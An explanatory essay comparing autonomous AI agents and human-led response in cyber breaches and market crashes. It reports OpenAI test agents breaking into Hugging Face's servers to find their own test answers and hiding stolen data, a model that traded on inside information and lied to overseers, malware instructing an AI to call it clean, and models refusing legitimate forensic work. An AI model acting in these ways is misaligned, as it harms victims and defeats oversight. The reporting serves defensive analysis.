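# Human or AI control of the response to cyber breaches and market crashes

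## How breaches and market crashes are handled, and who can act

A cyber breach is an intrusion into an organisation's computers, usually to steal data or to encrypt it and demand a ransom. A market crash is a fall in prices so steep that it sets off more selling. In both, losses can mount faster than the people responsible can contact each other. Software has taken some emergency steps by itself for decades, and people now disagree about how much further AI agents should go. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, without step-by-step instruction. Some people would let agents act on their own in the first minutes of an emergency. Others want people to lead the response and would use AI only to analyse what happened. Those in the middle would let machines act, but only within limits that people have set in advance.

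### A breach, from first alert to final report

Two US government documents give the usual sequence for responding to a cyber breach. *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers civilian federal agencies. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is for organisations of any kind.

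The response to a breach starts with detection. An alert may come from an automatic sensor, an employee or an outside company that noticed odd traffic. CISA considers this phase often the hardest, because someone has to decide whether anything has happened at all. Intruders often use tools already on the machine, so an attack can look like an administrator installing updates remotely.

The next step is triage, or sorting the alerts. There are far too many for people to read, so NIST recommends using software to filter them down to a manageable number. Analysts then check whether the remaining alerts are real, estimate how serious they are and rank them. NIST advises ranking them by factors such as how important the affected machine is and how far the intruder has got, rather than handling them in order of arrival. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online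 that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement.

Containment means stopping a breach from spreading. Responders isolate computers, cut off sections of the network, block traffic at the firewall and change administrators' passwords. Isolating a computer also interrupts the work of anyone using it. If the suspicious activity was harmless, this needless disruption is called false containment.

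CISA warns that some attackers monitor the defence and switch methods, so defenders want a full picture of the intrusion before they respond, but the intruder remains inside while they investigate. Some teams divert the attacker into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can study what the attacker does. NIST cautions that deliberately delaying containment in this way can be dangerous, since the attacker may use the time to compromise other systems.

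Who may take these steps depends on how large they are. Incident handlers, the staff or contractors who do the daily work, can usually act on a single machine. Senior leadership may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service. An outside security provider can switch services off only if its contract gives it that authority, and NIST wants the contract to state this beforehand.

After containment, responders remove the intruder by wiping machines, rebuilding them from clean copies, installing patches and resetting passwords. CISA advises rebuilding the hardware as well if the attack involves rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide in the deepest layers of a computer. Attackers often leave several back doors, and if responders miss one, they may have to return to the analysis stage. Recovery means reconnecting the rebuilt systems, testing them and watching for the intruder's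 return. NIST notes that response and recovery once took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

The last phase is after-action analysis, in which responders reconstruct what happened, why, and what it affected. They look for the root cause, gaps in their sensors, and orders that nobody had clear authority to give. This work depends on evidence from earlier phases, so CISA wants responders to copy a machine's memory and disk before anyone wipes the machine.

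The debate over AI agents is mostly about triage and containment. Speed matters less in recovery, since a ten-minute team discussion makes little difference when the server being rebuilt will be out of service for a week anyway.

### A market crash, lever by lever

NIST suggests naming one lead for each security incident, but nobody has that role in a market crash. Several institutions can each intervene, and each does so for its own reasons.

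The trading firm and its broker are closest to the orders. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order before it goes out. The checks reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes or duplicates. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by SEC staff, explains that the checks are needed because errors in automated trading compound rapidly and one firm's errors can spread across the market. The broker must control the checks itself, so its customers cannot loosen them when trading goes badly.

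If something gets past the checks, the firm can cancel its orders or use a kill switch, a control that stops its automated activity at once. At the futures exchanges covered by CME Group's *Kill Switch*, the trading firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades and the exchange can all use the switch. It blocks new orders in under a second, though cancelling existing ones can take longer. The firm keeps its positions and cannot trade out of them through the blocked connection. Turning the switch off is deliberately slower. Under Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, firms must contact the exchange's trade desk or wait for the next trading session, and Nasdaq also requires a phone call.

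An exchange can stop trading for everyone with a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's site for investors, says that trading in a single US stock pauses for five minutes if the price reaches the edge of its permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that oversees US brokers. Its *Guardrails for Market Volatility* adds that all other markets must observe the pause, and that the stock's home exchange can extend it by another five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. In severe falls, FINRA and the exchanges halt the whole market.

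The clearing house stands behind the exchange and guarantees trades in case one side fails to pay. It protects itself by holding deposits from its members, called margin, and demands more when their positions lose value. The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which does this for US options, proposed in a filing with the SEC to revalue members' positions every five minutes instead of every 40, with automatic alerts when losses pass a threshold. A person can still decide whether to demand money. Under another OCC filing with the SEC, an officer of the clearing house may issue the margin call after a verified jump in a member's risk. Members of the National Securities Clearing Corporation, the equivalent body for US shares, must generally pay within an hour of the demand, according to NSCC (2022). A member short of cash may have to sell shares to raise it, so a margin call that protects the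 clearing house can also make a crash worse.

The central bank can lend cash to banks and dealers against collateral, so that they don't have to dump assets to meet their obligations. On October 20, 1987, the morning after US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to do this. On March 17, 2020, it announced a lending facility for large bond dealers, and it opened the facility three days later, which is quick for a public institution but far slower than a kill switch.

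Markets have no real counterpart to wiping a machine and restoring it from a backup. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices, but most trades stand. Regulators do analyze crashes afterward, but this takes time. US regulators took almost five months to publish their joint report on the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when prices plunged and rebounded within minutes.

### Fixed rules and AI agents

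Most of the systems described so far use fixed-rule automation, software that takes a set action when a set condition is met. Security teams have long used it in firewalls and in scripted playbooks that run the same steps after the same alert. Stock markets have used it since the first circuit breakers, which Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* dates to 1988.

Slankamenac told IT-Online that generative AI differs because it can consider the circumstances of an alert, combine evidence from several tools and choose an available response that fits. FINRA's *GenAI* similarly defines AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming".

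Suppose an employee's account logs in at 3 a.m. from another country. A fixed rule disables the account or does nothing, depending on how it was written. An agent could look up whether the employee is travelling, check what the account did next and pick a response. Or suppose a share price drops 8% in a minute. A fixed rule pauses trading whatever the cause. An agent working for a fund could read the news and decide to hold, sell or buy.

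People can read a fixed rule beforehand and know what it will do, but a flexible agent is harder to predict. FINRA warns that an agent's many-step reasoning can be hard to trace even afterwards, and that agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give them. Unlike a price band, an agent also takes in text, so an attacker can plant instructions in an email or a log file in the hope that the agent will follow them.

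Some products use more context than a firewall but have far less freedom than an agent that can run any command. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature, for example, uses several kinds of machine learning to judge whether an attack is under way, then takes one or more steps from a short menu, such as isolating a device or disabling an account. Results from such a product carry over only partly to agents with wider powers.

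Finance is at an earlier stage. The brokers FINRA oversees most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information. Ruppert writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokers are beginning to explore types of AI agents that include ones that devise strategies and execute trades.

### Three degrees of human control

Under human approval, often called human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if a person agrees. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes settings in which the software finds a malicious file and waits for permission to deal with it. If nobody answers within seven days, the request lapses as though someone had refused it. The trading equivalent is the "soft" block in FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. When an order exceeds a limit, a staff member reviews it and records a reason before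 releasing it.

Under human supervision, also called "human on the loop", the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. Attack disruption is meant to work this way, since staff can release an isolated device or restore an account at any time. In trading, staff watch algorithms that place orders automatically, and FINRA lists kill switches among the controls for algorithms that go wrong.

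Autonomous action means that the machine acts without anyone needing to watch. Microsoft recommends this for malicious files and calls it full automation. The software deals with the file and records the action in a history log. The five-minute pause in trading a single stock is also autonomous, because no official decides whether to impose it, yet it is about as simple as automation gets. How much freedom a machine has from people is separate from how much judgement it exercises, though arguments about "autonomous AI" often confuse the two.

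Supervised software can also end up acting autonomously without anyone choosing that. Microsoft published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Microsoft's attack disruption software isolated a compromised computer 128 seconds after the first detection. The software took 102 of those seconds to reach a decision and 12 to isolate the computer. QNET's staff did nothing in that time. They could have reversed the isolation later, but nobody was in a position to prevent it. The case suggests how little time a supervisor may have, though it is a single example chosen by the vendor and doesn't show how fast such responses typically are.

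### The main emergency actions compared

The times for shutting down a service and for central bank lending are approximate because both depend on how soon the right people can meet.

| Action | Who can take it | How fast | How easily undone | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | Security staff or software | Seconds to a few minutes | Easily: staff release it | One employee |
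| Disable a user account | Security staff or software | Seconds to a few minutes | Easily: staff restore it | One person, or many if a shared service runs on the account |
| Shut down a critical service | Usually senior leadership | Minutes to hours | Slowly: staff must restart and check it | Everyone who uses the service |
| Use a kill switch on a trading firm | The firm, its clearing firm or the exchange | Under a second to block new orders | By contacting the exchange; cancelled orders do not return | The firm, its customers and those who trade with it |
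| Pause one stock | The exchange, by automatic rule | After 15 seconds at the price limit | Ends after five or ten minutes; missed trades are gone | Everyone trading that stock |
| Halt the whole market | The exchanges and FINRA | At once when the threshold is reached | Ends on a schedule; missed trades are gone | Every investor in the market |
| Issue a margin call | The clearing house | Payment generally due within an hour | Cash can go back; forced sales cannot | The member, and holders of whatever it sells |
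| Lend in an emergency | The central bank | Hours to days | Borrowers repay over weeks or months | The whole financial system |

### Effects on everyone else

If a company isolates a laptop, the intruder may notice and try another route, but other companies' computers are no more or less safe than before. A mistaken isolation also does little harm, because staff can reverse it. Microsoft puts the precision of its containment detectors at 99% or higher, so up to one containment in a hundred may affect something harmless.

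Selling in a market changes the price for everyone else. Charles Schwab describes the 1987 crash as largely a feedback loop, in which falling prices frightened some traders into selling, which pushed prices down further and frightened more traders. A trading halt also affects the rest of the market, because people who need cash and cannot sell the halted stock may sell something else. A mistaken sale harms others besides the firm that made it, and that firm cannot reverse the sales that other people made in response.

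Many AI agents acting at once can do more harm in a market crash than in a cyber breach. If a thousand companies install the same security agent and each isolates its own infected laptops, no company makes another's breach worse. If a thousand funds use the same trading agent, they might all sell in the same minute and deepen the crash. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) argued that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. A good record of isolating laptops one at a time is therefore weak evidence about trading agents, whose results depend on what all the other agents do.

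## The case for letting AI agents act on their own

The main argument for letting AI agents act without asking permission is speed. Supporters say that if an attack or a crash moves faster than people can confer, waiting for a person's approval means responding too late. In security, the argument comes largely from executives who already use or sell automatic defences. In finance, two economists have used it to develop proposals for central banks.

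### What security executives want

On March 23, 2026, a panel at RSAC, a large annual security conference in San Francisco, discussed human approval. Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud and president of its security products, called it "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning an attack by AI agents. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) also quotes Emma Smith, the head of security at the telecoms company Vodafone, who said human approval was no long-term solution for operations at scale. Shaun Khalfan, the head of security at PayPal, said his company had already dropped it for some uses.

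DeSouza runs a business that sells security products, so he gains if companies agree with him. Smith and Khalfan protect companies whose main business isn't security, so their support probably counts for more. But Khalfan's example is much narrower than deSouza's claim. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports Khalfan as saying that PayPal removes the person where it is 100% certain that a pattern of activity is harmful. A company that certain could block the pattern with a fixed rule and would hardly need an agent's judgement.

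Smith's reasoning has a similar gap. She said that security teams rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on automated controls that they can prove over time. A firewall rule is such a control, but an agent that may choose a different step each time is harder to prove. Her point therefore supports automation in general more than it supports agents.

None of the three proposed removing people altogether. They mostly wanted people to supervise AI agents instead of approving their actions. Smith wanted people to watch the process and learn from it rather than review every action. In an interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Three insights you may have missed from theCUBE's coverage of RSAC 2026* (2026), deSouza said people should set the policies and guardrails and monitor what happens.

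### From fast attacks to fewer approvals

The argument starts with the speed of attacks. DeSouza told the panel that breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first system to another, had fallen from over ten minutes to under 30 seconds. ITPro's *RSAC Conference day three* reported that Rob Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, cited MIT research at the 2025 conference that found AI agents can run attack sequences 47 times faster than human operators.

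Defenders also get more alerts than their staff can read. SiliconANGLE cites an estimate that the world was short of 3.5 to 4 million security professionals in 2025, so companies can't solve this just by hiring. Giving defenders AI agents doesn't help much if a person must approve everything the agents do, because each agent adds more actions to review. Smith warned that people could end up with the boring job of approving AI actions. *RSAC 2026*, a report by Montenegro and Ashley (2026) for the analyst firm Futurum, calls reliance on human intervention an unscalable band-aid.

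Once software gathers the evidence, most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for a person. At QNET, Microsoft's software needed only 128 seconds. A ten-minute wait for someone to notice, read and approve the request would have made up more than four-fifths of the total response time. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, argues that the time teams allow for validating and escalating an alert has become the weakness. It adds that a disengaged analyst who approves actions without understanding them provides no real oversight.

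The advocates therefore conclude that companies must stop requiring human approval for at least some actions, but they differ on how to choose those actions. Curt Aubley, the chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous defence, would choose them by how important the machine is. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) urges companies to take AI "off the leash", yet the system he describes still lets people approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems, and only low-risk machines are handled fully automatically.

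Randall Degges of Snyk, which also sells security software, told IT Brew that a company should log every decision its AI makes and have a person judge whether they would have made the same one. As agreement approaches 100%, he said, the company can stop asking for human review. This seems a sensible test for routine alerts. It is weaker for rare and serious attacks, since the log will contain few of them and a reviewer who agrees with the AI may also be wrong.

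Most security teams have not gone this far. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security software, 14% of security professionals said their AI could take some remedial actions on its own. Another 70% said it needed human approval, and 13% said it could only make recommendations. Among executives, 18% thought their AI had high autonomy, a slightly higher share than among other staff, so some executives may not know how their own teams work.

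### Automatic containment in practice

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption software contains attacks without waiting for approval. It first combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. An unusual login or an unusual command may be harmless on its own, but the two together on one employee's machine are more suspicious. Microsoft uses several kinds of model to weigh this evidence, including neural networks, decision trees and small language models. The software then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls.

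Microsoft's software acts only if its confidence is high enough. The company measures this confidence by precision, the share of a detector's alarms that turn out to be real attacks. It tests new detectors in an audit mode, then releases them gradually, and its experts continue to review what the software does after release.

The software's response depends on where the attacker is. It can isolate a device by blocking nearly all its network traffic while keeping the connections security staff need to investigate it. It can also disable a user's account, or leave it active but stop the attacker from using it on protected computers. Isolation expires after a set time, in case staff forget to lift it. Customers can exempt particular devices and accounts from automatic containment, though Microsoft advises against this because an attacker could use the exempted ones.

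The analyst learns of the action after the software has taken it, through a label on the incident in the queue, a yellow banner describing the action, and a diagram showing which devices and accounts the software has contained.

At QNET, an employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to download more code. Two detection systems raised the alarm within the same second. The software isolated the computer because the malicious code was already running there and there was no sign that the attacker had moved elsewhere. Microsoft quotes the chief information officer of QNET's parent group, who said that staff could now concentrate on root causes instead of racing to contain the attack. Here the machine handles the emergency and people analyse it afterwards, which is the reverse of the division of labour that supporters of human-led response prefer.

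The case also doesn't fit well with deSouza's figures. If an intruder can reach a second system in under 30 seconds, software that takes 128 seconds will often be too late to stop that move. It could still limit later damage, but removing the person doesn't by itself make the defence as fast as the attack.

Microsoft has also published broader figures, all self-reported. In an older post based on its 2024 security report, Microsoft said the software stopped ransomware attacks in three minutes on average. That speed would matter a good deal, since attackers can encrypt thousands of devices in under five minutes, according to the same post. Microsoft also said it disabled and contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months.

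The post describes an attack in early 2024 on a multinational company with about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers. Microsoft's software protected the user devices, and another vendor's product protected the servers. Attack disruption started within two minutes of Microsoft recognising the attack and saved more than 2,000 devices in the first wave. In the second wave, over 99% of the devices Microsoft protected escaped encryption, but the attacker encrypted every server. Servers and user devices are different targets, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the other product waited for human approval, so we can't tell from this case how much of the difference came from acting automatically.

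The error figures also need careful reading. According to the older post, the software acted only above 99.99% confidence, whereas the current documentation puts precision at 99% or higher. These may be different measures, but across 120,000 containments, a 1% error rate would mean 1,200 mistakes and a 0.01% rate would mean 12. Precision doesn't count attacks the software missed, and Microsoft itself decides which containments were correct, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

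### Automatic lending in a financial crisis

Central banks have no comparable record, but *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that they will need automatic responses too. Both authors are researchers rather than vendors. Jon Danielsson directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann works at the Bank of Canada, though he doesn't speak for it.

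Their argument starts with the choice a bank faces when a shock hits. It can stay in the market, perhaps buying what others are selling in panic, or it can run by selling risky assets and withdrawing its funding from others. The first to run gets the best prices. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 owing money to several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

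Banks already use AI heavily in managing their cash. If these systems all join a run, Danielsson and Uthemann expect a crisis that once took days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours. They write in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that most official lending still depends on human decisions and even committee meetings. Even the three days the Federal Reserve needed in March 2020 would be too long.

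They also think that a slow central bank makes a crisis more likely. If a bank's AI predicts that official help will come too late, running becomes the safer choice. Cyber defence has no close equivalent, because a slow security team makes a breach more damaging but doesn't turn harmless users into attackers.

Making the banks slow down instead would be difficult. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson points out that a bank using AI gains an advantage, which forces its competitors to follow. He and Uthemann therefore want the authorities to develop their own AI, controlled by the departments responsible for financial stability rather than the IT department. Since a leading system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, they suggest working with a vendor in the authority's own country.

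The law often stops authorities from pooling their data, so the economists propose federated learning. Each authority would train a model on its own data and share only the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The authorities could then combine the weights into a common model.

Next, Danielsson and Uthemann would connect the authorities' AI directly to the AI of private firms. A central bank's system could query a bank's system about how it would react to a fall in prices or an offer of emergency loans. By querying many firms' systems, the central bank might find the point at which the firms would all start selling, and the intervention most likely to stop them. This depends on truthful answers, but Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model traded illegally on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

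Danielsson and Uthemann's last main proposal is emergency lending that starts without a meeting. In the simpler version, banks would automatically get access to cash or securities when market indicators crossed a preset level. Some large non-banks might qualify too. In the more ambitious version, the central bank's AI would monitor the market, test possible interventions through its links to private firms and carry out the best one, either alone or under human supervision. They think central banks will probably need both versions.

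The simpler version follows fixed rules, so it supports letting a system act without approval but not giving an agent much discretion. It also shares a weakness that Danielsson identifies in other financial rules, which is that AI is very good at exploiting rules that are known and don't change. Firms could take more risk if they knew exactly when the central bank would rescue them. Danielsson and Uthemann would try to limit this by setting in advance what collateral borrowers must provide and how much the central bank would discount its market value.

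### Fast mistakes and slow ones

The most serious objection to letting AI agents act on their own is that they can repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops them. A person who isolates the wrong computer will probably notice before isolating 500 more, but software with a faulty detector may not stop. An attacker might also cause the mistakes deliberately. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported on a SANS Institute paper warning that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use Microsoft's automatic containment to disable all user accounts.

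In markets, early signs of a crisis are hard to tell from noise. Danielsson warns in his slides that systems with a lower threshold for action can all rush to sell at the same time while the signs are still uncertain. He and Uthemann also concede that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from earlier ones and the necessary data arrives too late. This weakens the case for letting a central bank's AI choose the intervention.

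Advocates reply that doing nothing can also be a mistake, and often a serious one. Aubley accepts that outcomes "won't always be perfect" but says defenders currently give attackers a head start of 241 days on average. That figure supports the argument less than it seems to, because the ten minutes someone might spend considering a request would account for very little of a 241-day delay.

A rough calculation makes the reply more convincing for small actions. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an alarm is real. Let D be the harm from waiting for approval during a real attack, and F the harm from containing something harmless. Acting at once is better if 0.99 × D is greater than 0.01 × F, or in other words if F is less than 99 times D. This comparison is generous to waiting, because it assumes that a person would catch every false alarm. Isolating a laptop easily meets this condition if the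 attacker is about to spread. Shutting down a hospital's records system might not, which is a good reason for Aubley's exception for high-value systems.

Nobody can estimate an equivalent of the 99% figure for financial crises, because there have been too few and they differ too much. Danielsson and Uthemann rely more on deterrence. They argue that fewer banks should run if their AI can count on help arriving in time. Some false alarms might then be tolerable, at least for lending, because a central bank that mistakenly lends against good collateral can usually get its money back, unlike a fund that sells by mistake.

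## The case for human-led response with AI kept to analysis

Human-led response is still normal practice, as Darktrace's survey showed. Its supporters disagree about how much AI should do during an emergency. In the strict version, people detect and contain the problem, and AI is used only afterwards to help work out what happened. In the broad version, AI may also detect, investigate and recommend during the emergency, but it may not act.

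Few large security teams could follow the strict version, because without AI they would have to sort their alerts with older tools or leave more of them unread. It is easier to follow in markets, where a circuit breaker can stop trading without AI. Many brokers already come close to following it, since they mostly use generative AI to summarise documents, though perhaps more out of caution or habit than principle.

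The broad version overlaps with human approval. If an agent recommends isolating a server and an analyst agrees, it makes little practical difference which of them sends the command. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, described one form of human approval in its account of RSAC 2026. Agents must stop and get a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk step, such as transferring money or deploying code. The signature also records who agreed.

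Two speakers at the conference argued for keeping people in charge, at least for now. David Boda, the chief security and resilience officer at Nationwide Building Society, a British mortgage lender, said he wouldn't let an agent lead his defence today, but that it was his job to make this possible in future because organised crime would start using the technology. He disagrees with deSouza mainly about timing.

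Erez Yalon leads security research at Checkmarx, which sells security software. He told IT Brew that many organisations say their security isn't mature enough to cope with more employees, and that these organisations aren't ready for AI to control their security either. Presumably this is because every new employee needs an account with the right permissions, and a company that loses track of those would have the same trouble with an agent, which may have far wider permissions. Yalon found removing people completely "hard to consider" at the moment.

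### Why people should lead

An AI agent may see that a server is sending odd traffic without knowing that the server runs tonight's payroll. An employee might know this and could block one connection instead of shutting the server down. Similarly, a clearing house officer might know that a member has cash arriving within the hour, and that a margin call now would force it to sell into a falling market.

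This argument is weaker at night, when the person on call may be new or work for an outside provider, and the people who know how much harm an outage would do may be asleep. Companies can also write down some of this knowledge beforehand, as Microsoft's customers do when they exempt particular machines from automatic containment, but the list will miss anything that has changed since it was last updated.

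Someone also has to answer for the interruption. If a bank's payments stop for an hour, its customers and regulators will want to know who stopped them and why. But a company can be accountable for an action that no person approved. A US broker is responsible for its order checks even when software rejects an order by itself. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a person responsible for an agent, but that person doesn't necessarily have to approve every step.

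The remaining argument is that people can correct a mistake in analysis before it does harm. If an AI wrongly concludes that a laptop is infected and only recommends isolating it, an analyst can check the evidence and decline. AI agents can act too readily. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* cites a test of four leading models, published in February 2026. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but false-positive rates ranged from 45% to 82.5%. Companies have since released newer models.

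However, this protection works only against false alarms. If the AI classifies a real attack as unimportant, the analyst gets no recommendation to check, and the attack continues. Something like this happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the intruder in Hugging Face's production systems turned out to be a set of OpenAI models under test.

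Hugging Face later published a timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier, who quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline describes the intruder as one agent, but the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

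noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents took 7,677 actions on Saturday, July 11 and 3,892 on Sunday. Nearly two-thirds of the activity therefore fell on a weekend.

The damage was serious but could have been much worse. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to hold test problems and solutions. They were looking for the answers to their own test, but iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that they got partial answers to a different one.

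AI helped find the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company used a language model to sort its security alerts, and that the connection between several of them exposed the attack. Rob Lee, the former SANS research chief, wrote for SANS that each early probe, taken alone, was too minor for anyone to escalate.

But the warning did not reach the staff on call in time. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), an AI security agent combined the signals correctly but misjudged how serious they were and failed to alert anyone. In noze's account of the same timeline, however, the signals were never combined during the attack. According to both, the alerts should have had a higher priority. This was a mistake in analysis, and it did harm even though the AI had no power to act.

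Once people were involved, they closed the entry paths, cut internal network access and replaced credentials, even on groups of servers that the agents hadn't directly accessed. They also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left harmless test code around the network that closely resembled rootkits, and whenever responders couldn't tell the difference, they rebuilt the machine. Rebuilding was slow and presumably expensive. Supporters of human-led response want people to make this sort of decision because it depends on how much disruption the company can bear.

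Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The responder still decides what to do next.

### Reconstructing the attack

AI was most useful in the investigation. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that reconstructing the intruder's actions by hand was impractical because thousands of failed attempts hid the few that succeeded.

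The log was also hard to read because the intruding agents had filled parts of it with incoherent text and had split, scrambled and compressed the data they stole. A simple scan found some of the stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys, but the team found four times as many after a model helped work out the scrambling method. A company that replaced only the secrets found in the first scan would have left most of the stolen ones working.

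The comparison of hours with days is Hugging Face's own estimate, and noze points out that no outside investigator has confirmed the company's account. Still, the recovered secrets are a concrete result that is hard to dismiss as publicity.

This case supports the broad version much more than the strict one. Under the strict version, Hugging Face would have had no AI to flag the intrusion. It also couldn't have used AI on the log until it decided the emergency was over, and responders can't be sure they have shut an intruder out until they know which credentials it holds.

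### Models that refused to help

The team first tried to do this analysis with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safety guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

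The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face did so, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against guardrails on hosted models. If a model dropped its guardrails for anyone claiming to be a responder, attackers could get past them by making the same claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that give vetted security professionals access to less restricted models, but a company has to apply. Lee advises against relying on such exceptions and recommends testing an open-weight model before an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns companies not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

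This is easier for Hugging Face than for most companies. Tech Trenches notes that Hugging Face's business is hosting models, and that it owns the hardware and employs engineers who can set up a large model at short notice. A regional hospital with a small IT team could hardly do the same over a weekend.

The refusals are also a problem for autonomous defence, because an agent built on a hosted model might refuse to examine an attack halfway through containing it. At Hugging Face, people noticed the refusals and found another model. Without people involved, the company would have needed to foresee the problem and set up an automatic switch to another model.

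Attackers can also try to mislead a model that does cooperate. Tech Trenches describes a malicious program from June 2025 that included a message instructing any AI examining it to report it as clean. The attempt failed on both models that the security company Check Point tried. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, later tested seven models and found that subtle deception could work, but that planting more than a thousand comments tended to reveal the deception to some models. An analyst can correct such a false report only if something prompts a second look.

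### Whether automatic containment would have shortened the intrusion

The agents were fast, but they needed hours to get deep into the network. They went from their first foothold to full control of server machines in 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that they went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator control of several server clusters in under 13 hours.

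They got that control at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, and their last recorded action came more than 39 hours later. If someone had received a page on Saturday night and taken a full hour to cut network access, the intrusion would have ended about a day and a half sooner. The company lost far more time by failing to alert people than it would have lost while they decided what to do. The incident didn't properly test human speed, because the on-call staff didn't get the alert when they should have, though an opinion article in SC Media treats it as evidence that defence at human speed has failed.

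Automatic containment could have been quicker still, if it had recognised the attack. The security company Rapid7 suggests watching for dataset-processing jobs that unexpectedly try to access cloud credentials, stores of secrets or the company's internal services, because such jobs have little reason to do so. Since the incident, Hugging Face has added tools that flag access tokens used from unexpected places. Blocking known malicious websites would have helped little, because the agents sent their commands through reputable public services.

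However, the system had to judge that the odd behaviour was serious as well as recognise it, and according to ZenML, Hugging Face's AI got that judgement wrong. An agent that underrates an attack won't contain it, even if it has the power to. Hugging Face could have told the AI to act on weaker evidence, but it would then have contained more harmless activity by mistake.

For small actions this might still have been worthwhile. Stopping one data-processing job does little harm because the company can restart it, so the software could act on fairly weak evidence. Cutting a whole cluster off from the network would disrupt many more people and should need a stronger reason. But stopping a single job probably wouldn't have ended the intrusion. The agents worked from short-lived sandboxes, rebuilt their foothold when they lost one and switched channels when something blocked them. They could try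 again as long as the entry paths stayed open, and someone had to identify those paths before they could be closed.

Decoys offer a simpler trigger. Lee recommends scattering fake credentials and systems around a network. Employees have no reason to use a fake password, so any attempt to use one is a strong sign of an intruder. Agents also find it hard to tell fakes from the real thing. A fixed rule could block the source at once without any judgement about severity, much as in the cases where PayPal has already removed the person.

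Hugging Face was also lucky in its intruder. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the company's timeline, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode that simulates actions without carrying them out. An intruder who wanted a ransom would have behaved differently. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack that same month. Ransomware can spread so fast that a responder paged within minutes may be too late to prevent the damage. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence for human-led response to slow theft but not to fast destruction.

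### A warning that people dismissed

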